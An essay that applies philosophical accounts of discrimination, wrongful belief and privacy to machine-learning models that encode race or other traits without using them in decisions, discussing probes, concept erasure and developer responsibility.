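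Ruth infers that Samuel is Black, and she also holds the prejudice that Black people are worth less. Few people would object to the inference alone, which she could hardly avoid making. A probe for race finds only the model's equivalent of that inference, so a theory that implies Ruth's prejudice is wrong doesn't automatically imply that there is anything wrong with the model.

Treating Samuel equally has to mean that his race made no difference to the decision, which is a stricter test than whether the result was defensible. If Ruth picked the White candidate every time two candidates were equally good, a fair interviewer could have made any one of her decisions, but race would have settled them all. A model that adds points for one group to equalise interview rates also fails this test, even if there are good reasons for the extra points.

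The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* (2026) gives a generic definition on which discriminating against someone means disadvantaging them because of a trait. Samuel has lost nothing, so Ruth doesn't seem to have discriminated against him. Some philosophers reply that disadvantage isn't necessary, because a person can hold a discriminatory belief without ever acting on it. Others keep the definition and argue that Ruth's belief already disadvantages Samuel by making her more likely to treat him badly. This risk argument applies fairly well to models, because a new prompt or retraining could cause an unused encoding to affect the output. The strength of the complaint then depends on how likely that is.

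### Why discrimination is wrong

On the simplest account, discrimination is wrong because it harms people. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defends a version that gives extra weight to harms to people who are already badly off. Ruth did Samuel no harm, so on this account her decision wasn't wrong, although she may still have a bad character.

Some defenders of the harm account want to condemn harmless discrimination as well. Richard Arneson suggests that we may do best to follow a general rule against discrimination, even when breaking it would do no harm, because people are bad at spotting the exceptions. Shu Ishida argues that discrimination frustrates a reasonable preference not to be discriminated against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Ishida then has to explain why this preference is reasonable without relying on the claim that discrimination is harmful.

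On the harm account, whether it is wrong for a model to infer someone's group depends on the expected consequences. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the next update will make a hiring model start using race, and that it would then wrongly reject 50 of the next 1,000 Black applicants. The expected harm is one wrongful rejection. If erasing race would make the model less accurate and cause it to wrongly reject five of those applicants, it would be better to leave the information in and test each update. Giving extra weight to harms to a disadvantaged group doesn't change this, because both harms fall on the same group.

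Other philosophers think discrimination is wrong because it is disrespectful. In 1992 Larry Alexander argued that discrimination is wrong, whatever its effects, when a person is "judged incorrectly to be of lesser moral worth and is treated ...". Ruth made that judgement about Samuel but didn't treat him accordingly, so her decision isn't wrong even on this account. Alexander has since rejected the account.

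Eidelson's *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) gives a broader account, where discrimination is wrong when it shows disrespect for someone as a person. Giving a person's interests less weight than other people's without good reason is disrespectful, even without hostility or a false belief about anyone's worth. If Ruth's prejudice never entered her thinking about the job, she gave Samuel's interests their full weight when she made the decision.

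Thomsen (2023), in *No Disrespect*, imagines two people who treat a group in the same way for the same statistical reasons. One believes that the group's members have equal moral worth and the other doesn't, but neither belief affects what they do. It would be strange to call only one of them disrespectful, so a belief seems irrelevant if it doesn't affect how someone acts.

A prejudice can also affect someone's reasoning without changing the outcome. In another of Thomsen's examples, a student, Adam, is deciding whom to invite to a study group. Because Fatima is Arabic, he gives less weight to how much she would benefit, but he also enjoys the company of Arabic people. The two effects cancel out, and he invites her. On Eidelson's account, Adam has disrespected Fatima as much as if he had left her out. Thomsen thinks this verdict is wrong and that Adam did the right thing for bad reasons.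 Fatima might disagree if she found out, so this example is less decisive than the one about inert beliefs.

A network can have the same structure as Adam's reasoning. Suppose an early layer subtracts two points from everyone in group B and a later layer adds two points back:

*result = (q − 2g) + 2g = q*

Resetting *g* changes no decision, so by the earlier definition the model doesn't use the group. But switching off the later adjustment would expose the penalty it cancels. Thomsen's criticism of Adam's character doesn't apply to a network, which has no character, and nobody in B has lost anything. The better reason to worry is that retraining could change either the penalty or the later adjustment without changing the other.

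### Demeaning messages and looming costs

In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. Whether an act demeans depends on its social meaning, which comes from history and context, and on whether the person acting has power over the person affected. It doesn't depend on anyone's intention or on whether the victim feels insulted. Because of how employers have treated women in the past, firing someone for being a woman is demeaning in a way that firing someone for having a three-syllable surname is not.

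Ruth has power over Samuel, but she expressed nothing. A list of numbers that nobody reads also expresses nothing. But a company whose product printed "probably Black" beside each applicant's name would be publicly presenting race as relevant to the job, even if every recruiter ignored the label. An auditor who printed the same label to check for discrimination, though, wouldn't be telling anyone that Black applicants are worth less.

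A standard objection is that social meaning has no moral weight of its own. A tourist might repeat a local slur without knowing what it means and hurt nobody. If the tourist has done nothing wrong, then demeaning acts may be wrong only because of the harm they do or the carelessness of people who ought to know better. On that view, the printed label would still be objectionable if it upset applicants or influenced recruiters, but the unread numbers would be harder to object to.

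Sophia Moreau's account is more favourable to Samuel. It concerns deliberative freedom, the freedom to make decisions about one's life without having to treat certain traits, or other people's assumptions about them, as drawbacks. A gay employee who has to think about whether to mention a partner at work lacks this freedom even if the employer never does anything.

Samuel doesn't know what Ruth thinks, so her thoughts didn't affect his deliberations this time. But if he knows that many interviewers think as she does, he may leave a Black students' association off his résumé or use a different first name. Applicants who hear that hiring software can work out their ethnicity may do the same. This burdens their choices before any model makes a decision, even if the model turns out to be fair.

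This is perhaps the best argument that an inference can give someone a real moral complaint even if it is never used, though it has limits. Applicants presumably fear that the model will use their ethnicity, and a believable assurance that it won't would remove most of the burden. Moreau also thinks people have a right to a deliberative freedom only where denying it fails to respect their capacity to run their own lives, and where respecting it wouldn't unduly set back other people's interests. A patient has a weaker claim against a diagnostic model that encodes age, for example, if erasing age would lead to worse diagnoses for others.

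### Can a belief wrong someone?

All these accounts start from how people act. Basu, in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, argues that we can also wrong people simply by what we believe about them. Her closest parallel to Ruth is Jake, a security guard who believes that Jada has stolen the purse she is carrying out of the shop. He dislikes the company and doesn't care about theft, so he treats her exactly as he would have if he had thought the purse was hers. Basu thinks he has still wronged her.

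Basu anticipates the reply that Jada hasn't suffered and will never know. If a man's partner cheats on him and he never finds out, she says, most people would agree that the partner has wronged him. So a person can be wronged without being harmed or knowing about it. But cheating is an act, so the comparison shows only that a secret act can wrong someone, not that a secret belief can. Basu's stronger evidence is that we care what others believe about us, and not only because we worry about what they will do next.

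Another objection is that we can't choose our beliefs and nobody can have a duty to do something outside their control. Basu replies that philosophers disagree about how much control we have over our beliefs and about whether duties require control.

Accurate beliefs pose a harder problem. Basu imagines a waiter named Spencer who expects a Black diner to tip badly. Spencer cites studies showing that Black diners tip less on average, and he claims to feel no hostility. Basu grants that he may have read the evidence correctly. An unjust society can produce true statistics that support ugly beliefs about individuals. She still thinks that Spencer wrongs the diner. *Doxastic wrongs, non-spurious generalizations and particularized beliefs* likewise argues that a belief can wrong someone without being false or unflattering.

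But this seems to require people to ignore evidence. In a 2019 paper, Basu and Mark Schroeder tried to avoid this conflict between morality and evidence by arguing that a belief that could wrong someone requires more evidence than usual. On their view, if the evidence falls short of that higher standard, the belief is unjustified as well as wrong, so morality never forbids a belief that the evidence supports.

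Enoch and Spectre reject both versions in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*. In an example they take from Basu and Schroeder, a recovering alcoholic comes home smelling of wine that a colleague spilled, and the partner concludes that the drinking has started again. The belief hurts, but it would hurt in much the same way if the partner reached no conclusion and only raised the probability from 10% to 80%. A higher standard for outright belief doesn't explain the hurt in that second case, since it's hard to see how someone could have a duty not to adjust a probability in response to relevant evidence.

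The example matters for models because they mostly work with probabilities rather than settled beliefs. If only settled beliefs can wrong people, a theory of wrongful belief will barely apply to a score that moves from 0.1 to 0.8. But if changes in probability can also wrong people, any accurate statistical system might wrong huge numbers of people whenever it processes new data.

Enoch and Spectre also doubt that a person can sincerely think "the evidence shows that my friend did it, but for moral reasons I won't believe it". They accept that people in these cases have often done something wrong, such as failing to ask for an explanation or blaming somebody too quickly, but they distinguish this from the belief itself. Suppose that 16 of the 20 non-white people at a party are waiters. A guest who sees one of the 20 can correctly estimate an 80% chance that the person is a waiter. Asking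 for a drink without checking carries a one in five chance of insulting a fellow guest. On their view, the guest can be at fault for making the request, or for failing to keep an open mind, without being at fault for the estimate.

Even if Basu is right, her argument doesn't cover every inference about race. She says that some beliefs with racial content aren't racist and don't wrong anyone, and she leaves it to later work to say which ones do. Her examples involve a supposed thief, a supposed bad tipper and, in *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*, a diner mistaken for a waiter. The belief that Samuel is Black isn't like these, particularly when it's true and Samuel makes no secret of it. Basu's view gives us much less reason to say that Ruth wrongs Samuel by noticing his race than by thinking less of him.

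### Bad intentions and permissible acts

Judith Thomson offers a more general argument that supports judging Ruth's decision without considering her thoughts. Thomson imagined a doctor who wants to kill a patient he envies and gives the patient a large dose of a painkiller, believing it will be fatal. In fact the dose is safe and exactly what the patient needs. The doctor is clearly a bad person, but giving the drug was the right thing to do, and another doctor should have done the same. Thomson argues that people who think intentions make acts wrong are confusing a judgement about the person with a judgement about the act.

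T. M. Scanlon largely agrees, but he treats discrimination as an exception. An employer is free to dismiss people for many reasons, so it seems that only the reason behind a dismissal can make it wrong. If so, reasons matter in cases like Ruth's. But it doesn't follow that she acted wrongly, because her prejudice wasn't her reason for anything.

Hellman (2005), in *It's Not the Thought That Counts*, denies that discrimination is an exception. Consider a homeowner who refuses to sell to a buyer because the buyer is Black. Hellman argues that the refusal is wrong because the buyer's race affected the decision, even if the owner didn't want race to play a part and never noticed that it had. The owner's motive seems to make the difference because the owner could have refused over the buyer's poor credit or decided not to sell at all. But on Hellman's view, a secret prejudice doesn't make a decision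 wrong unless it affects that decision.

Hellman's test is very close to the definition of use, and we can apply it to a network without deciding whether the network has intentions. Alexander described a pool attendant who opens the pool when white swimmers approach and closes it when Black swimmers approach. Opening and closing a pool are both permissible, so Alexander thought we need to know the attendant's purpose to see that the real rule is "whites only". Hellman calls this circular, because it assumes that the real rule is whatever the attendant intends. The case of models supports her side, because an engineer can reset the encoded group and find that a network applies different rules to different groups, even though the network has no purpose.

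She also mentions that orchestras hold auditions behind a screen, because even a director who is trying to be fair may judge men and women differently. Concept erasure is a bit like putting a screen inside a model. But orchestras use the screen because it's so hard to keep what you see from affecting your judgement, not because seeing a violinist wrongs her. If an orchestra could somehow confirm that its director's judgement didn't depend on seeing the players, the main reason for the screen would disappear.

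Some philosophers still think that attitudes can make acts wrong. Garrett Cullity and Daniel Wodak argued in 2025 that when people show contempt for a marginalised group by discriminating against its members, the contempt is itself part of the group's lower standing in society. That's a plausible reason to treat a racist dismissal as worse than an arbitrary one. But their argument applies only when an attitude is expressed through discrimination, and Ruth kept hers to herself.

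### Does a model believe anything about race?

Applying any of this to models requires some view of what a representation is. A representation at least carries information, but something can carry information without having beliefs, as tree rings do about a tree's age. Similarly, a probe can predict race from the representations of a network with random weights, but it would be absurd to say that the network believes a patient is Black.

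A belief normally does more than correlate with the facts. If someone asked Ruth about Samuel's race, her belief would shape her answer, and she would revise that belief if she learned it was mistaken. Philosophers disagree about what belief requires, but on many accounts a belief must be able to guide what the believer says or does. An encoding that affects none of a model's outputs can't do this. The claim that beliefs can wrong people therefore applies least to models that encode race but never use it, which are the models whose fairness is in question here.

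Language models complicate this question because one model produces many kinds of output. A model might ignore race when it scores an application but still answer correctly when someone asks about the applicant's race. The model then has the encoding available for other purposes but doesn't use it for hiring, much like Ruth's own knowledge. Some philosophers would call this a belief, or something close to one, but the belief would only be that the applicant is Black, and Basu's argument requires a more objectionable one. The argument would apply better to a model that internally represents Black applicants as less trustworthy but doesn't act on it. A probe for race can't detect that representation because it tests only whether the groups are distinguishable.

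When a probe gives a 93% chance that an applicant is Black, the estimate comes from a classifier that an auditor built, using labels the auditor supplied. The model itself may never have computed anything equivalent. If explicitly estimating someone's race wrongs them, that objection applies more strongly to the auditor than to the model.

Race is a model's reason only if it counts for or against an applicant. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the motivational approach, a decision-maker discriminates only if they represent the victim as having a trait and treat that as a reason to disadvantage them. A model comes fairly close to this if it lowers an applicant's score because of an encoded group, but not if the encoding has no effect on the score.

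Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen consider an intermediate case, in which a decision-maker relies on a perfect proxy. Suppose that every woman in a firm is under 5′10″ and every man is taller, and a manager fires everyone under 5′10″ without thinking about sex. They argue in a 2025 paper that this is "non-direct" discrimination, a separate kind from both direct and indirect discrimination. Whether a neural network belongs in that category depends on whether its encoding counts as representing sex or only coincides with it. The women lose their jobs whether or not the manager thinks about sex, so the distinction probably matters more for classifying the wrong than for deciding whether there is one.

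Lily Hu raises a problem for anyone trying to prove that a trait made no difference. Suppose a male boss fires a woman for rejecting his advances, and we ask whether he would have fired her if she had been a man. If he isn't attracted to men, he would never have made the advances, so her sex explains the dismissal. If we imagine that he is attracted to the man as well, the dismissal still happens and her sex seems irrelevant. We have to decide what to hold fixed, and Hu argues that this decision already depends on what we think counts as sex discrimination. Engineers face the same choice when they reset a model's encoding of an applicant's race. They can leave the encoding of the applicant's membership in a Black students' association in place or change it too, and a model might pass one version of the test and fail the other.

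### Who is at fault if models have no attitudes?

If models have no beliefs, reasons or attitudes, accounts based on harm or demeaning messages still apply to automated decisions without much adjustment, because neither harm nor a demeaning message requires them. Alexander's early account does require them, so on that account such a model could never discriminate wrongly by itself. It is less clear whether Eidelson's account applies to models. He says that disrespect can consist in "the absence of appropriate recognition of someone's personhood", and a model doesn't recognise anyone as a person, but neither does a thermostat. The absence is a fault only in someone who ought to have recognised the person, and with a hiring model that means the people who built it or chose to use it.

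In *Wrongful discrimination as biased discrimination*, Munch and Steglich-Petersen argue instead that all wrongful discrimination shares the flaw of being biased, which needn't be a distinctively moral wrong. This account seems easier to apply to models, since we already call measuring instruments biased without attributing attitudes to them. An accurate encoding of race that doesn't affect decisions isn't obviously biased in any sense.

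Moving the fault to people brings back the puzzle about intentions. A prejudiced employer might buy a hiring model because he has heard that it can detect race and assumes that it will reject Black applicants. Suppose the model in fact never uses race, and its decisions are fair to everyone. Like Thomson's doctor, the employer has shown himself to be a bad person, but the applicants he rejected have no complaint about the decisions.

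Carelessness is probably a more common fault than malice. Moreau argues that people who adopt a neutral policy without considering how it affects a disadvantaged group can be guilty of a kind of negligence, because they fail to treat the group's interests as equal to their own. A developer who knows that hiring models sometimes use race, and releases one without checking, risks harming other people's job prospects. That seems wrong even if the model turns out to be fair, just as it's wrong to drive drunk even if you get home safely. A developer who finds that a model encodes race, tests whether the model uses that information, and tests again after each update has taken the group's interests seriously, and respect probably doesn't require more.

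A model can also wrong people without inferring their race. Hellman has argued that it's wrong to compound an earlier injustice. If past discrimination kept many Black children out of good schools, an employer who selects on schooling may add to that injustice, even though the criterion is neutral. A hiring model that doesn't encode race could do the same. If a model did encode race but gave it no weight, the encoding wouldn't compound the injustice.

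### The complaint about privacy

Samuel might instead object that his personal characteristics are none of the firm's business. This isn't a complaint about inequality, because a White applicant could make it too, and so could every applicant at once.

It has little force against Ruth, who could see Samuel's race when he walked in. It's much stronger for traits people can keep private, such as religion, sexual orientation or an invisible disability. Someone who deliberately leaves a chronic illness off an application has decided who gets to know about it. A model that infers the illness from gaps in the employment history overrides that decision, even if the inference is correct and the applicant gets the job.

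In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that people have too little control over what companies infer about them, and less than they have over data they provide themselves. They propose requiring companies to justify high-risk inferences in advance by explaining why the data are an acceptable basis, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is reliable. People could then challenge inferences they consider unreasonable.

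This is a sensible standard for a company that sets out to predict customers' sexual orientation. It doesn't fit an unused encoding very well, because nobody chose to make the inference and there is no purpose to justify. A developer might not know the encoding exists until somebody trains a probe to detect it.

Whether such an encoding invades privacy depends on what privacy means. If people lose privacy only when someone learns something about them, an encoding that nobody reads doesn't reduce Samuel's privacy, just as a stolen diary wouldn't while it stayed locked. If privacy means control over information, he may have lost some already, because the firm could read the encoding at any time. The second view explains why someone would want the diary back even if nobody had read it. But it also implies that Samuel loses some privacy whenever he gives a firm a document from which someone could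 infer his race, such as his résumé.

Consent won't easily solve the problem either. Applicants can't give informed consent to inferences that the developer doesn't know about. Other people's consent can also expose someone who didn't consent. If enough patients let researchers train a model on their scans and recorded race, the model can predict the race of a patient who never agreed.

For many models, erasure would protect privacy less than it seems to. A hospital that removes race from a diagnostic model's representations still has the X-rays, and networks can predict race from those almost perfectly. Erasure helps more when the hospital shares the representations without the scans, for example with a company building a new tool. That company could otherwise learn things about patients that it had no other way to find out. So the privacy complaint depends mostly on who can read the representations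 and what else they have, and a hospital can often address it better by restricting access than by changing the model.
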